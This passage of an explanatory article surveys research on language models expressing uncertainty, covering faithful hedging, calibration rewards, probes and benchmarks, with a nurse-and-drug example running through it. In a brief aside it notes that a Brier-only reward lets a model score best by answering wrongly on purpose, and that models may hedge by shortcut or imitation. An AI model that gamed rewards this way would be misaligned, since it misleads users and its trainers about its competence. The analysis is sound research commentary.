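In practice, a second language model estimates both terms. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to split each reply into assertions, rate the decisiveness of each assertion from 0 to 1, and compare each assertion with 20 further replies. A reply that didn't address the assertion counted as half a contradiction. The decisiveness ratings correlated at 0.67 with people's ratings of the same hedges in short answers, and at 0.68 with people's ratings of longer texts, so any single rating is rough.

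Suppose the assistant tells the nurse, "Drug A thins the blood, and it probably doesn't interact with drug B." The judge rates the two assertions 1.0 and 0.7 for decisiveness. All 20 further replies agree that drug A thins the blood. Of the same 20, 12 say the drugs don't interact, 6 say they do, and 2 don't mention it, so the model's confidence in the second assertion is 1 − (6 + 2 × 0.5)/20 = 0.65. The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0 and 0.05, and the faithfulness of the reply is 1 − 0.05/2 = 0.975. Without the word "probably", the second gap would be 0.35 and the score 0.825. That score is still fairly high because the easy claim about blood counts as much as the claim the nurse asked about.

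To compare models, researchers sort replies into ten bins by the model's confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and average the ten bin averages. This score is called conditional mean faithful generation, or cMFG. Binning prevents a model that rarely changes its answers from scoring well by always sounding certain. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because the gap between how certain it sounds and its confidence rises evenly from 0 in the most confident bin to 1 in the least confident.

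A model whose decisiveness is independent of its confidence can score above 0.5 on cMFG, although Yona and colleagues describe 0.5 as the score of any such model. If a model worded every assertion with a decisiveness of 0.5, the gap between its decisiveness and its confidence would average 0.25 across the bins, and its cMFG would be 0.75. A score of 0.7 can therefore come from hedges that follow the model's uncertainty or from moderate hedging of everything, and telling which requires other evidence.

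### The argument for the model's own uncertainty

Yona and colleagues start from evidence that confidence signals only partly separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones. In the studies they review, these signals have an AUROC of about 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Avoiding every error would therefore mean withholding many correct answers too, which developers are often unwilling to accept. They also argue that models have become more accurate on factual questions mainly by learning more facts, and much less by getting better at recognising which facts they lack.

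They resolve this by redefining hallucination as confident error, meaning false information given without suitable qualification. A wrong answer with an appropriate hedge then counts as a hypothesis for the user to check. Suppose a model has 60% confidence in each of a group of answers, and 60% of them are right. If it refuses to answer, users lose the right answers. If it states every answer flatly, 40% of them are confident errors. If it adds "60% sure" to each, users get all the right answers and a warning that any of the answers could be wrong.

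This target is also easier to reach than correctness, which requires accurate information about the two drugs. To be faithful, a model only needs to detect that its own confidence is 0.6 and choose words to match. A developer can check the result by sampling more replies, without an answer key.

Another advantage is that faithfulness applies to each answer, while calibration is a property of a whole set. Suppose an assistant answers questions about 100 rare drug pairs. It gives the same correct answer every time for 20 of them. It guesses on the other 80, denying an interaction in half its replies, and is right half the time. Overall it is right in 20 + 40 = 60 cases, so saying "60% sure" about every pair would be perfectly calibrated. A faithful assistant would say it was certain about the 20 and 50% sure about the 80. These figures are also calibrated, and they show the nurse which answers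 to check.

A faithful figure is still a frequency over a reference class, which here is the model's replies to one question. Fixing the question avoids the problem raised by Alfred, who belongs to several classes at once. But someone still has to choose the question's wording, and Cox and colleagues' results with paraphrased questions suggest that this choice can affect a chat model's answers.

Yona and colleagues also consider the objection that users prefer decisive answers. They reply that a hedge can apply to just one date or one line of code, and that they aren't asking for hedges in creative writing. They add that a model that can detect its own uncertainty can search the web only when it needs to.

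### Prompts and training for faithful hedges

Assistants don't do this well by default. Liu, Yona and colleagues tested 16 models on 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets. With no mention of uncertainty in the prompt, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. They often didn't hedge, even when their answers varied widely. The averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best of several simple instructions to express uncertainty, chosen separately for each model and dataset.

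The researchers then tried prompts inspired by metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. These prompts told the model that it was good at sensing its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedges. To find out which part mattered, the researchers also tested prompts with only the hedging advice. The results on PopQA, a set of trivia questions such as who directed a given film, were:

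| | Simple instruction | Hedging advice only | Metacognitive prompt with hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

Hedging advice alone accounted for about half or more of the improvement. Across all the tests, the full method raised cMFG by up to 61%, and human judges preferred its replies to those from a simple instruction 83% of the time. But none of the scores in the table exceeds the 0.75 that uniform, moderate hedging would get, so these scores alone don't show that the hedges followed the models' uncertainty.

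Liu, Yona and colleagues also found that methods for calibrating confidence to correctness can make hedges less faithful. One of them, Fact-and-Reflection, has the model list relevant facts and reflect on them before it gives its confidence. This method reduced cMFG from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29 across four models and four datasets. Temperature scaling had mixed effects.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, changed the model instead of the prompt. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, builds training examples from the model's own replies:

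1. Sample a reply to a question.
2. Split it into assertions.
3. Estimate the model's confidence in each assertion by checking it against the model's other replies.
4. Pick a hedge that people associate with that level of confidence, such as "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70 or "very likely" for 0.80 to 0.90.
5. Rewrite the reply with the hedge in it.

The researchers did this for ten replies to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and trained the model on the resulting examples, without needing an answer key. Because the examples contain the model's own answers in their original proportions, the model should learn to hedge without changing what it answers.

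Training raised cMFG from 0.52–0.53 to 0.71–0.79 for three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, while asking the untrained models to express uncertainty reached only 0.55–0.59. The largest, OLMo 2 13B, scored 0.78 on PopQA and nearly as well on two sets of questions it had not trained on. Its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points, and its mix of answers changed little. The hedges also varied with the question. The model nearly always named Woody Allen as the director of *Anything Else*, and it called that answer "very likely". It called it "unlikely" that Bryan Elsley directed *Two of Us*, since it had named several people for that film.

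However, the table of hedges can express low confidence misleadingly. It assigns "impossible" to confidence up to 0.1 and "almost impossible" to confidence up to 0.2, and the trained model used one of these two for 54% of its PopQA answers. If a model names a different dose each time a nurse asks, its confidence in any one dose may be only 8%. "It is impossible that the dose is 5 mg" would lead her to rule out 5 mg, although the model has no evidence against it. "I'm guessing, but perhaps 5 mg" would describe the model's uncertainty much better.

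Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, criticise both methods. They consider the sentences in Faithful Uncertainty Tuning repetitive, and they report that metacognitive prompting lowers accuracy, although the earlier study had found accuracy largely unchanged. Their own method trains a model to attach a numerical confidence to each sentence, and a second model then turns the numbers into hedges that suit the reader. During training, the model also predicts how faithful each of its replies is. If a reply is more faithful than average, the method multiplies the part of the learning signal that rewards faithfulness by

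1 + Z, where Z = 1 − (predicted faithfulness − measured faithfulness)².

Faithful replies therefore count for more when the model also judged them accurately. In tests on ten tasks, this improved results by up to 63% over standard reinforcement learning. The reward also includes correctness and calibration to correctness, because the researchers wanted to preserve both. This training method requires access to the correct answers, even though the target itself doesn't.

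### Whether a model's hedges have stable meanings

All these scores are based on how people interpret hedges. But a model could give "perhaps" its own meaning, for instance by using it whenever its confidence is around 0.9, and a hospital that learned this meaning could still interpret the model's replies. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, looked for such model-specific meanings in 13 models on 11 datasets. They estimated each model's confidence from repeated replies, then averaged it for each phrase over all the sentences in which the model used that phrase.

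The averages were fairly stable within a dataset. Estimating what GPT-5's phrases meant from some of a dataset's questions, then using those estimates to predict its confidence on the rest, gave an average error of 0.11. Using estimates from one dataset to predict its confidence on another gave an average error of 0.26. For the 13 models, the errors ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 within datasets and from 0.12 to 0.29 across them. A hospital that worked out what "probably" means in an assistant's answers about drug interactions could therefore misjudge by a wide margin what it means in the same assistant's answers about billing codes.

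The phrases also differed little in average confidence. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of these averages was typically 8% to 29% of their mean, even though the models' confidence on individual questions ranged from near 0 to 1. For most models, the phrases ranked in a similar order from one dataset to the next, with average rank correlations of about 0.7 to 0.9. But much of this consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. The presence of a hedge is therefore a fairly reliable indicator of these models' confidence, much more so than the choice between "likely" and "possibly".

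Metacognitive prompts made the phrases even harder to tell apart. The spread between phrases shrank in all four models that Liu and Cohan tested with such a prompt, and in Llama 3.1 8B it fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. One would expect this if such prompts raise cMFG partly by making models hedge more evenly. The result is a reason to distrust cMFG as the only measure of success, though it isn't proof, because the study measured the phrases' average confidence and not how decisive they would seem to a reader.

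### Accuracy signals inside the model

Repeated sampling measures a model's uncertainty from its answers. Researchers can also look for it in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process text. They usually use a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict some quantity. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, fitted one probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it states. They used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's actual accuracy, although the probe used only activations from before the model began to answer.

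A probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The cosine similarity between the accuracy probe and the stated-confidence probe was below 0.04 in every layer. This alone is weak evidence that the two signals are separate, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, and probes with quite different weights can give similar predictions. Miao and Ungar therefore also compared ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the two sets was 76° to 80°, depending on the layer, compared with 79° for random sets. In this model, the two signals seem to overlap little more than they would by chance.

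The relationship also changed with the prompt. Miao and Ungar calculated a second pair of directions from the difference between average activations in high and low cases. The two directions' similarity reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and −0.63 when one prompt told it to give both a rating and a solution. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a problem interferes with judging it. This explanation is doubtful because the combined prompt put the request for a rating first, and they recorded activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

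Their correction has two stages. The accuracy probe first estimates the model's chance of answering a question correctly. In a separate run, the model rates its confidence while the researchers add a multiple of the stated-confidence direction to its activations, with a strength chosen to bring the average rating to the probe's estimate. On a set of competition mathematics problems, this reduced the ECE as follows:

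| | Stated confidence | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

These figures average 50 ratings per question, and a user who saw only one rating would get a noisier figure. Despite the title, the target is correctness rather than the model's agreement with itself, and fitting the probe requires an answer key. The corrected rating is in effect the probe's estimate in the model's words. A hospital with access to the activations could show the nurse the probe's number directly.

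Other work has found that models lose calibration when they state their uncertainty. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared methods on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between samples, confidence expressed in words, and confidence stated as a number. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that when a model gave its forecasts of events 93% confidence, they were correct 70% of the time. A probe had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence.

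Yona and colleagues anticipate the objection that if models contain a good signal of whether they are right, developers should teach them to report that signal, and reporting their own consistency would be second best. They reply that this would require a representation of truth that works even for rare facts, and that existing probes often fail on new kinds of questions. The forecasting results partly support them. The probe was better calibrated than stated confidence but no better at separating right forecasts from wrong ones (AUROC 0.756 versus 0.758). Its ECE also rose to 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera, a source it was not fitted on. A probe can correct overconfidence, but it may not reveal errors that stated confidence misses.

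### A settled answer that is wrong

Suppose an assistant has learned the misconception about nosebleeds so thoroughly that 95 of 100 replies recommend tilting the head back. If it gives the nurse this advice and says it is 95% sure, its confidence is perfectly faithful to how often it gives that answer, but the advice is wrong. Asking again wouldn't warn her, because she would almost certainly get the same advice.

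Yona and colleagues call a confident error an honest mistake when it is faithful. They accept that it is still a hallucination and say that only more knowledge can fix it. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong, and that its faithful statements may then mislead users. They think earlier training should make answers correct, and they treat faithful wording as a separate step that makes the result of that training visible.

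It is fair to call the assistant's error an honest mistake, just as a doctor who repeats outdated advice in good faith isn't lying. But more knowledge isn't the only thing that can help. If a hospital finds that answers the model repeats 95% of the time are right only 70% of the time, it can display "70%" without teaching the model any medicine. The nurse still wouldn't know which answers were wrong, but would have reason to check more of the model's answers.

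The case for faithful uncertainty also depends on correctness. In the 60% confidence example, hedging was useful because 60% of the answers were right. Yona and colleagues state this condition, but the definition of faithfulness doesn't ensure that it holds. Their argument that the target is feasible doesn't depend on whether the answers are true, but their argument that it is useful holds only if agreement among the model's repeated answers is at least a rough guide to the truth.

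Post-training makes that guide less reliable. In the earlier example of preference training, a faithful assistant would have to change its statement from "70% sure" to "99% sure", even though "no interaction" would be right no more often than before. Yona and colleagues recognise the problem and list how to preserve base models' better-calibrated uncertainty as an open question. Until someone solves it, faithful statements will pass this overconfidence on to users. A developer could even raise faithfulness by training a model to give the same answer more often, so that its behaviour matched its confident tone. Eikema and colleagues guarded against this by checking that the mix of answers stayed nearly the same.

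Faithful uncertainty is still useful for the errors a model makes when its answers vary. In Zollo and colleagues' tests, agreement between sampled answers was far better than stated confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. A nurse who sees one reply can't tell how well it agrees with the other answers the model would give. If the reply stated that agreement faithfully, she wouldn't have to ask the same question many times to find out.

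### Whether there is a credence to report

Calling a model's mistake honest assumes that the model has beliefs it can report honestly. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask whether researchers who attribute credences, or degrees of belief, to language models mean it literally, whether such credences exist, and whether current methods could measure them.

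Keeling and Street's semantic claim is that researchers generally mean it literally when they say a model is confident. They argue that "the model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" is not shorthand for a probability of the next token, because researchers attribute confidence in claims about films and medicine, not just about which token comes next. They also reject the idea that researchers only want useful numbers and don't care what lies behind them, since many of these researchers say they want honest models. Lin, Hilton and Evans, who trained GPT-3 to state its confidence, warned that a model could be calibrated by "simply imitating a calibrated individual". The warning makes sense only if imitating someone's confidence differs from reporting one's own.

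The metaphysical claim is that language models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. Models' reports about themselves are weak evidence, since training on human text would produce such reports anyway. A better argument is that credences would explain some of what models can do, such as keeping track of a simulated space from text alone. Probes that use a model's activations to predict whether a statement is true add some support, but the state that carries this information need not be a belief. If a model had desires that happened to be stronger for true statements, a probe could use those desires to predict truth. A representation of true and false also might not come in degrees, as a credence must.

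Keeling and Street argue that even if models have credences, current methods may not measure them. A single stated figure is a random draw from several the model could have given. Token probabilities apply to words, not claims. To estimate the probability of a claim, one could add up the probabilities of "yes", "sure" and other words of agreement, then divide by the total for agreement and denial. But that leaves out replies such as "probably", which also express a degree of belief, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Rewording the question would also change the result.

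Keeling and Street are more hopeful about answer agreement, but agreement depends on settings that the user controls. Suppose a model denies an interaction with probability 0.7 and affirms it with probability 0.3, each in a single token. Halving the temperature squares both probabilities before rescaling them, so the probability of denial rises to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%. Doubling the temperature lowers it to 60%. If the model has a credence, it presumably doesn't change when someone adjusts a setting. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from training, usually 1, and sampling from all possible tokens. Eikema and colleagues sampled in this unbiased way to build their training data. Liu, Yona and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the most probable replies rather than drawing them at random, so their confidence figures may differ from how often a user would see each answer.

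Even with the right settings, nobody has described a mechanism that would make the spread of a model's answers match its credence. Yona and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by defining the model's uncertainty as its tendency to give conflicting answers. That tendency exists whether or not the model believes anything, and a hospital can measure it at the settings it uses. But the definition also weakens the claim of honesty. "I'm 80% sure" would accurately predict what the model will say when asked again, but it would express a belief about the drugs only if the undescribed mechanism that Keeling and Street point to exists.

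Imitation is a problem for this standard too. The assistant that said "60% sure" about all 100 rare drug pairs could have copied the figure from pharmacists who are right about such pairs 60% of the time. Repeated sampling would reveal the mismatch, because the assistant gives the same answer every time for 20 of the pairs. Other imitation would be harder to detect this way. Yona and colleagues warn that a model may learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a question mentions something rare, without sensing its own state. Because models tend to give less consistent answers about rare things, the shortcut would score well on most tests. It would fail on a rare drug that the model happened to have learned thoroughly, or on a common one about which its training text was inconsistent. Good scores on more trivia questions can't rule the shortcut out. A better test would change how consistently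 the model gives an answer, for example by training it on a few new facts about a rare drug, and check whether its hedges change while the question stays the same.

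## Calibration to correctness on a set of questions

Researchers usually test calibration by marking a model's answers to a set of questions and counting how many were right at each level of stated confidence. Suppose an assistant recommends tilting the head back for a nosebleed in 95 of 100 replies and says it is 95% sure. Its confidence matches how often it gives that answer, but it fails when compared with a correct answer key because the advice is wrong.

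Developers can also use the marks to train a model. This requires a scoring rule under which the model scores best by stating its true chance of being right.

### Why the Brier score rewards honest figures

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right, and the assistant states a confidence of q. Its Brier score is (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong, so on average it is

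p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term doesn't depend on q, and the second term is zero only when q = p. Lower scores are better, so the assistant gets its best average score by honestly stating p. With p = 0.7, stating 70% gives an average score of 0.21, stating 90% gives 0.25 and stating 100% gives 0.30.

Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, the average penalty at p = 0.7 would be 0.7 − 0.4q. That is 0.42 if the assistant honestly states 70% and 0.30 if it falsely states 100%, so it would do best by claiming certainty about anything more likely than not.

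The logarithmic rule is also proper, but it penalizes confident errors much more heavily. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a game in which a model answers 50 four-option questions and sees its score after each one. An answer given with 90% confidence earns 55 points if it is right and loses 87 if it is wrong. An answer given with 99% confidence earns 60 or loses 187. A model with a 90% chance of being right would therefore average about 41 points per question by stating 90% confidence and about 35 by stating 99%.

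Fang and colleagues then put the record of the game into the prompt for new questions and told the model to think step by step. Averaged over four models and three sets of questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.311 to 0.130. Most of the drop came from the step-by-step reasoning, which alone reduced the ECE to 0.166, while the game record alone reduced it only to 0.279.

The p in the derivation is a frequency over the set of answers that the assistant can't tell apart. If the assistant can't distinguish common drug pairs from rare ones, the best single figure for both depends on how many of each are in the set.

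### Turning the score into a reward

Reinforcement learning for reasoning models usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier score from this reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 or 0. A right answer at 90% earns 0.99, a wrong one at 90% earns −0.81, and a wrong one at 10% earns −0.01. For an answer with probability p of being right, the average reward is

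p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

The model does best by stating q = p. Its average reward is then p², so it should also choose the answer most likely to be right.

The correctness term keeps a model from earning more reward by answering wrongly on purpose. If the reward were only the negative Brier score, an answer with a calibrated confidence of 70% would earn −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, the highest possible score. Adding correctness doesn't fix this problem for the logarithmic rule. An answer with a calibrated confidence of 50% would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, which is still less than the 0 earned by a deliberate mistake. The proof by Damani and colleagues therefore requires a scoring rule whose penalties are bounded.

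They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. From two-thirds of the questions they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six other sets of questions:

| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
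|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Trained on correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Trained with the calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward barely reduced accuracy. On the other sets, it more than halved the calibration error compared with training on correctness only, but confidence and accuracy still differed by an average of 21 percentage points. After training on mathematics instead, models had an expected calibration error on mathematics of 0.10 with the calibration reward, compared with 0.26 with the correctness reward.

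The model also wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating a confidence figure. The analysis improved calibration less than the reward did. Removing it raised the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.03 to 0.09, while adding it to the model trained only on correctness lowered that model's ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

When Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA, they counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the key, so the model learned to predict whether its answer would match exactly. If the key is "USA", a model that is certain of the country but unsure which name the key uses should give "the United States" less than full confidence, and a nurse would take that as doubt about the answer.

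Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train the confidence tokens directly. The model answers a question and writes "Confidence:", and the method then reads the probability wᵢ that the model gives to each figure i from 0 to 100. The loss is

sum of wᵢ × (correct − i/100)².

By the same derivation as before, figure i contributes an average of wᵢ × [p(1 − p) + (i/100 − p)²]. The loss is therefore lowest when the model puts all its probability on the figure nearest to 100p, such as 67 for an answer with a two-in-three chance of being right. Nobody has to supply the correct confidence for each training example, because the method uses only whether each answer was marked right or wrong.

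Li and colleagues also trained on HotpotQA, and tested on four other sets covering school mathematics, trivia, multi-step reasoning and common misconceptions. The ECE changed as follows:

| | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Other four sets, before | Other four sets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.226 | 0.125 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.380 | 0.210 |
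| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.254 |

The gains are smaller on new questions, and the Qwen model stayed badly calibrated even on the kind of question it was trained on.

A later comparison is less encouraging. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*. Averaged over four sets of questions, the trained models' stated confidence had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.20. A confidence score computed from how much the untrained models' repeated answers varied had an only somewhat worse ECE, 0.17 to 0.26, and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.74 to 0.79, compared with 0.68 to 0.70). The trained Llama model also stated different levels of confidence in different replies that gave the same answer. A hospital that can ask each question several times may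 therefore gain little from this kind of training, although a nurse who sees a single reply could still benefit.

### Models that almost never state a low figure

Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that a model produces. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examines this limit in models that start out overconfident. The researchers sampled ten replies to each training question from three open reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and the stated values clustered around the same few high numbers whether the answer was right or wrong.

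The pressure on a model to state a given figure more often is provably proportional to how often it already states it. Suppose a model says "95%" in 99 of 100 replies and "30%" in the other, and that training compares eight replies to each question. Only about 8% of questions will produce any reply with "30%", so training can seldom reinforce that figure, even when it would have scored better.

When researchers trained Qwen3-8B with the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted among a few high confidence values until their average roughly matched its accuracy, without learning which answers deserved less confidence. Its accuracy dropped by 39.1% from an easier set of mathematics problems to a harder one, while its average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

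Their remedy is to add supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. They sample 50 replies to each question and set the confidence in each reply to the average of the model's success rate on the question and the reply's own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the model succeeds in 40% of its attempts, right replies get 70% and wrong ones 20%, so the average confidence is still 40% (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20%). They then select replies so that every confidence level is equally common in the training data, and they train on the reasoning only where the answer was right. Across five methods of reinforcement learning and 16 sets of questions, models that began this way ended up better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with similar accuracy.

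### Confidence in an answer and forecasts of success

The two numbers in that average measure different things. A model that succeeds in 40% of its attempts at a problem should forecast a 40% chance of success before it starts. Once it has an answer, its confidence should depend on that answer, since a wrong answer may contain a step that looks doubtful.

A perfect forecast can therefore be a poor guide to a particular answer. Like the assistant that always said 60%, a model that gives 40% to all its attempts at this problem is calibrated but doesn't separate the right attempts from the wrong ones. The forecast would help a nurse decide whether to ask the assistant or call the pharmacist, but she needs the second figure to decide whether to act on the reply.

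Researchers have to choose a test that matches the kind of confidence they are measuring. *Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small and frontier models on command-line tasks, asks the model to estimate its probability of success after seeing only the instructions. It averages five such estimates and subtracts the model's success rate over repeated attempts, which is the right comparison for a forecast.

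Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a figure before they solved a problem and again after showing them their own answer. He compared both figures with whether that one answer was right:

| | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
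| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

Seeing an answer usually improved the confidence estimates, most of all for Claude on mathematics, where its forecasts had been no better than chance at identifying the problems it would solve. On logic puzzles, Claude's estimates were worse after answering than before, on both measures.

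### How current models score

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 four-option questions that they wrote themselves and keep private. There are 50 questions of each of four kinds: physical puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model answered every question three times, with a percentage.

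Someone who guessed at random and always said 25% would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. The best models' scores varied too much between runs to tell whether they did better than the volunteer.

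The random guesser is a misleading standard for the weaker models, though. A guesser who is usually wrong, and says so, gets a good Brier score because the outcomes are easy to predict. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) uses a fairer baseline, a constant confidence equal to the system's own accuracy. A score below that baseline means that the confidence carries information about individual answers, and that this outweighs any miscalibration. Applied to some of the results from *Confidence Bench*, it gives:

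| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of a constant equal to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.1 scores just below the random guesser, but its confidence is clearly better than none. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's confidence is much worse than none, so a nurse would do better to ignore its percentages and remember only that it is right 55% of the time. Of the two leaders, Gemini owes more of its score to being right, while Claude owes more to confidence that tracks whether its answers are right. The volunteer, who was right less often than either, gained the most from well-chosen confidence.

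On the unknowable questions, the better models tended to give 25% confidence and were right more often than that. The prompt may have encouraged the 25% ratings by defining 25 as a random guess among the four options.

Newer models have had less thorough tests. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) tested several flagship models with a chart-reading quiz built from 34 underlying questions. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated an average confidence of 89% and was right 97% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated 98% and was right 97% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also stated 98%, but was right only 84% of the time. Sánchez also had models search a folder of financial documents for answers. Adding irrelevant documents lowered accuracy by 4 to 18 percentage points, and he reports that the models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

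Gemini 3.1 Pro thus ties for first place on one set of questions and is 14 points overconfident on another. The two tests also differ in other ways, but changing the questions is enough to produce such a reversal.

### The mix of easy and hard questions

Take a model that always says it is 90% sure, and is right on 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. If a share e of the questions is easy, its accuracy is 0.60 + 0.35e:

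| Share of easy questions | Accuracy | Verdict on "90% sure" |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 5 points underconfident |
| Six in seven | 90% | Perfectly calibrated |
| Half | 77.5% | 12.5 points overconfident |
| None | 60% | 30 points overconfident |

As with the common and rare drug pairs, whether the model counts as calibrated depends on the mix of questions. Training with a calibration reward would not by itself remove this dependence. If the model can't tell easy questions from hard ones, it will learn to state its overall accuracy on the training mix, which will be wrong for a mix with a different share of easy questions. If it can tell them apart (discrimination) and states its actual accuracy on each kind, 95% for easy questions and 60% for hard ones, it will be calibrated on any mix of the two.

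Real models fall in between because their confidence follows difficulty, but not closely enough. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. Overall, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic questions from a law school admission test, where they averaged 59% accuracy, but nearly all were underconfident on the easier science trivia and reading comprehension questions. Psychologists have known of this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard–easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so when questions get harder, confidence falls by less than accuracy does. A model can therefore appear overconfident partly because the test was hard.

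### Testing against a known frequency

Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to study difficulty separately from subject, so every question has the same form. The model is given a person's sex and the age they have reached. It guesses their age at death and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the true age.

LifeEval calculates the correct confidence for each question from US life tables, which give the probability that a person who has reached one age will die at each later age. If the model guesses that the person will die at age k, with a margin of r years, the correct confidence is the sum of these probabilities from k − r to k + r. An ordinary test can only compare a stated confidence, such as 34%, with whether the answer was right, so it needs many answers before it can show that the model's confidence is wrong.

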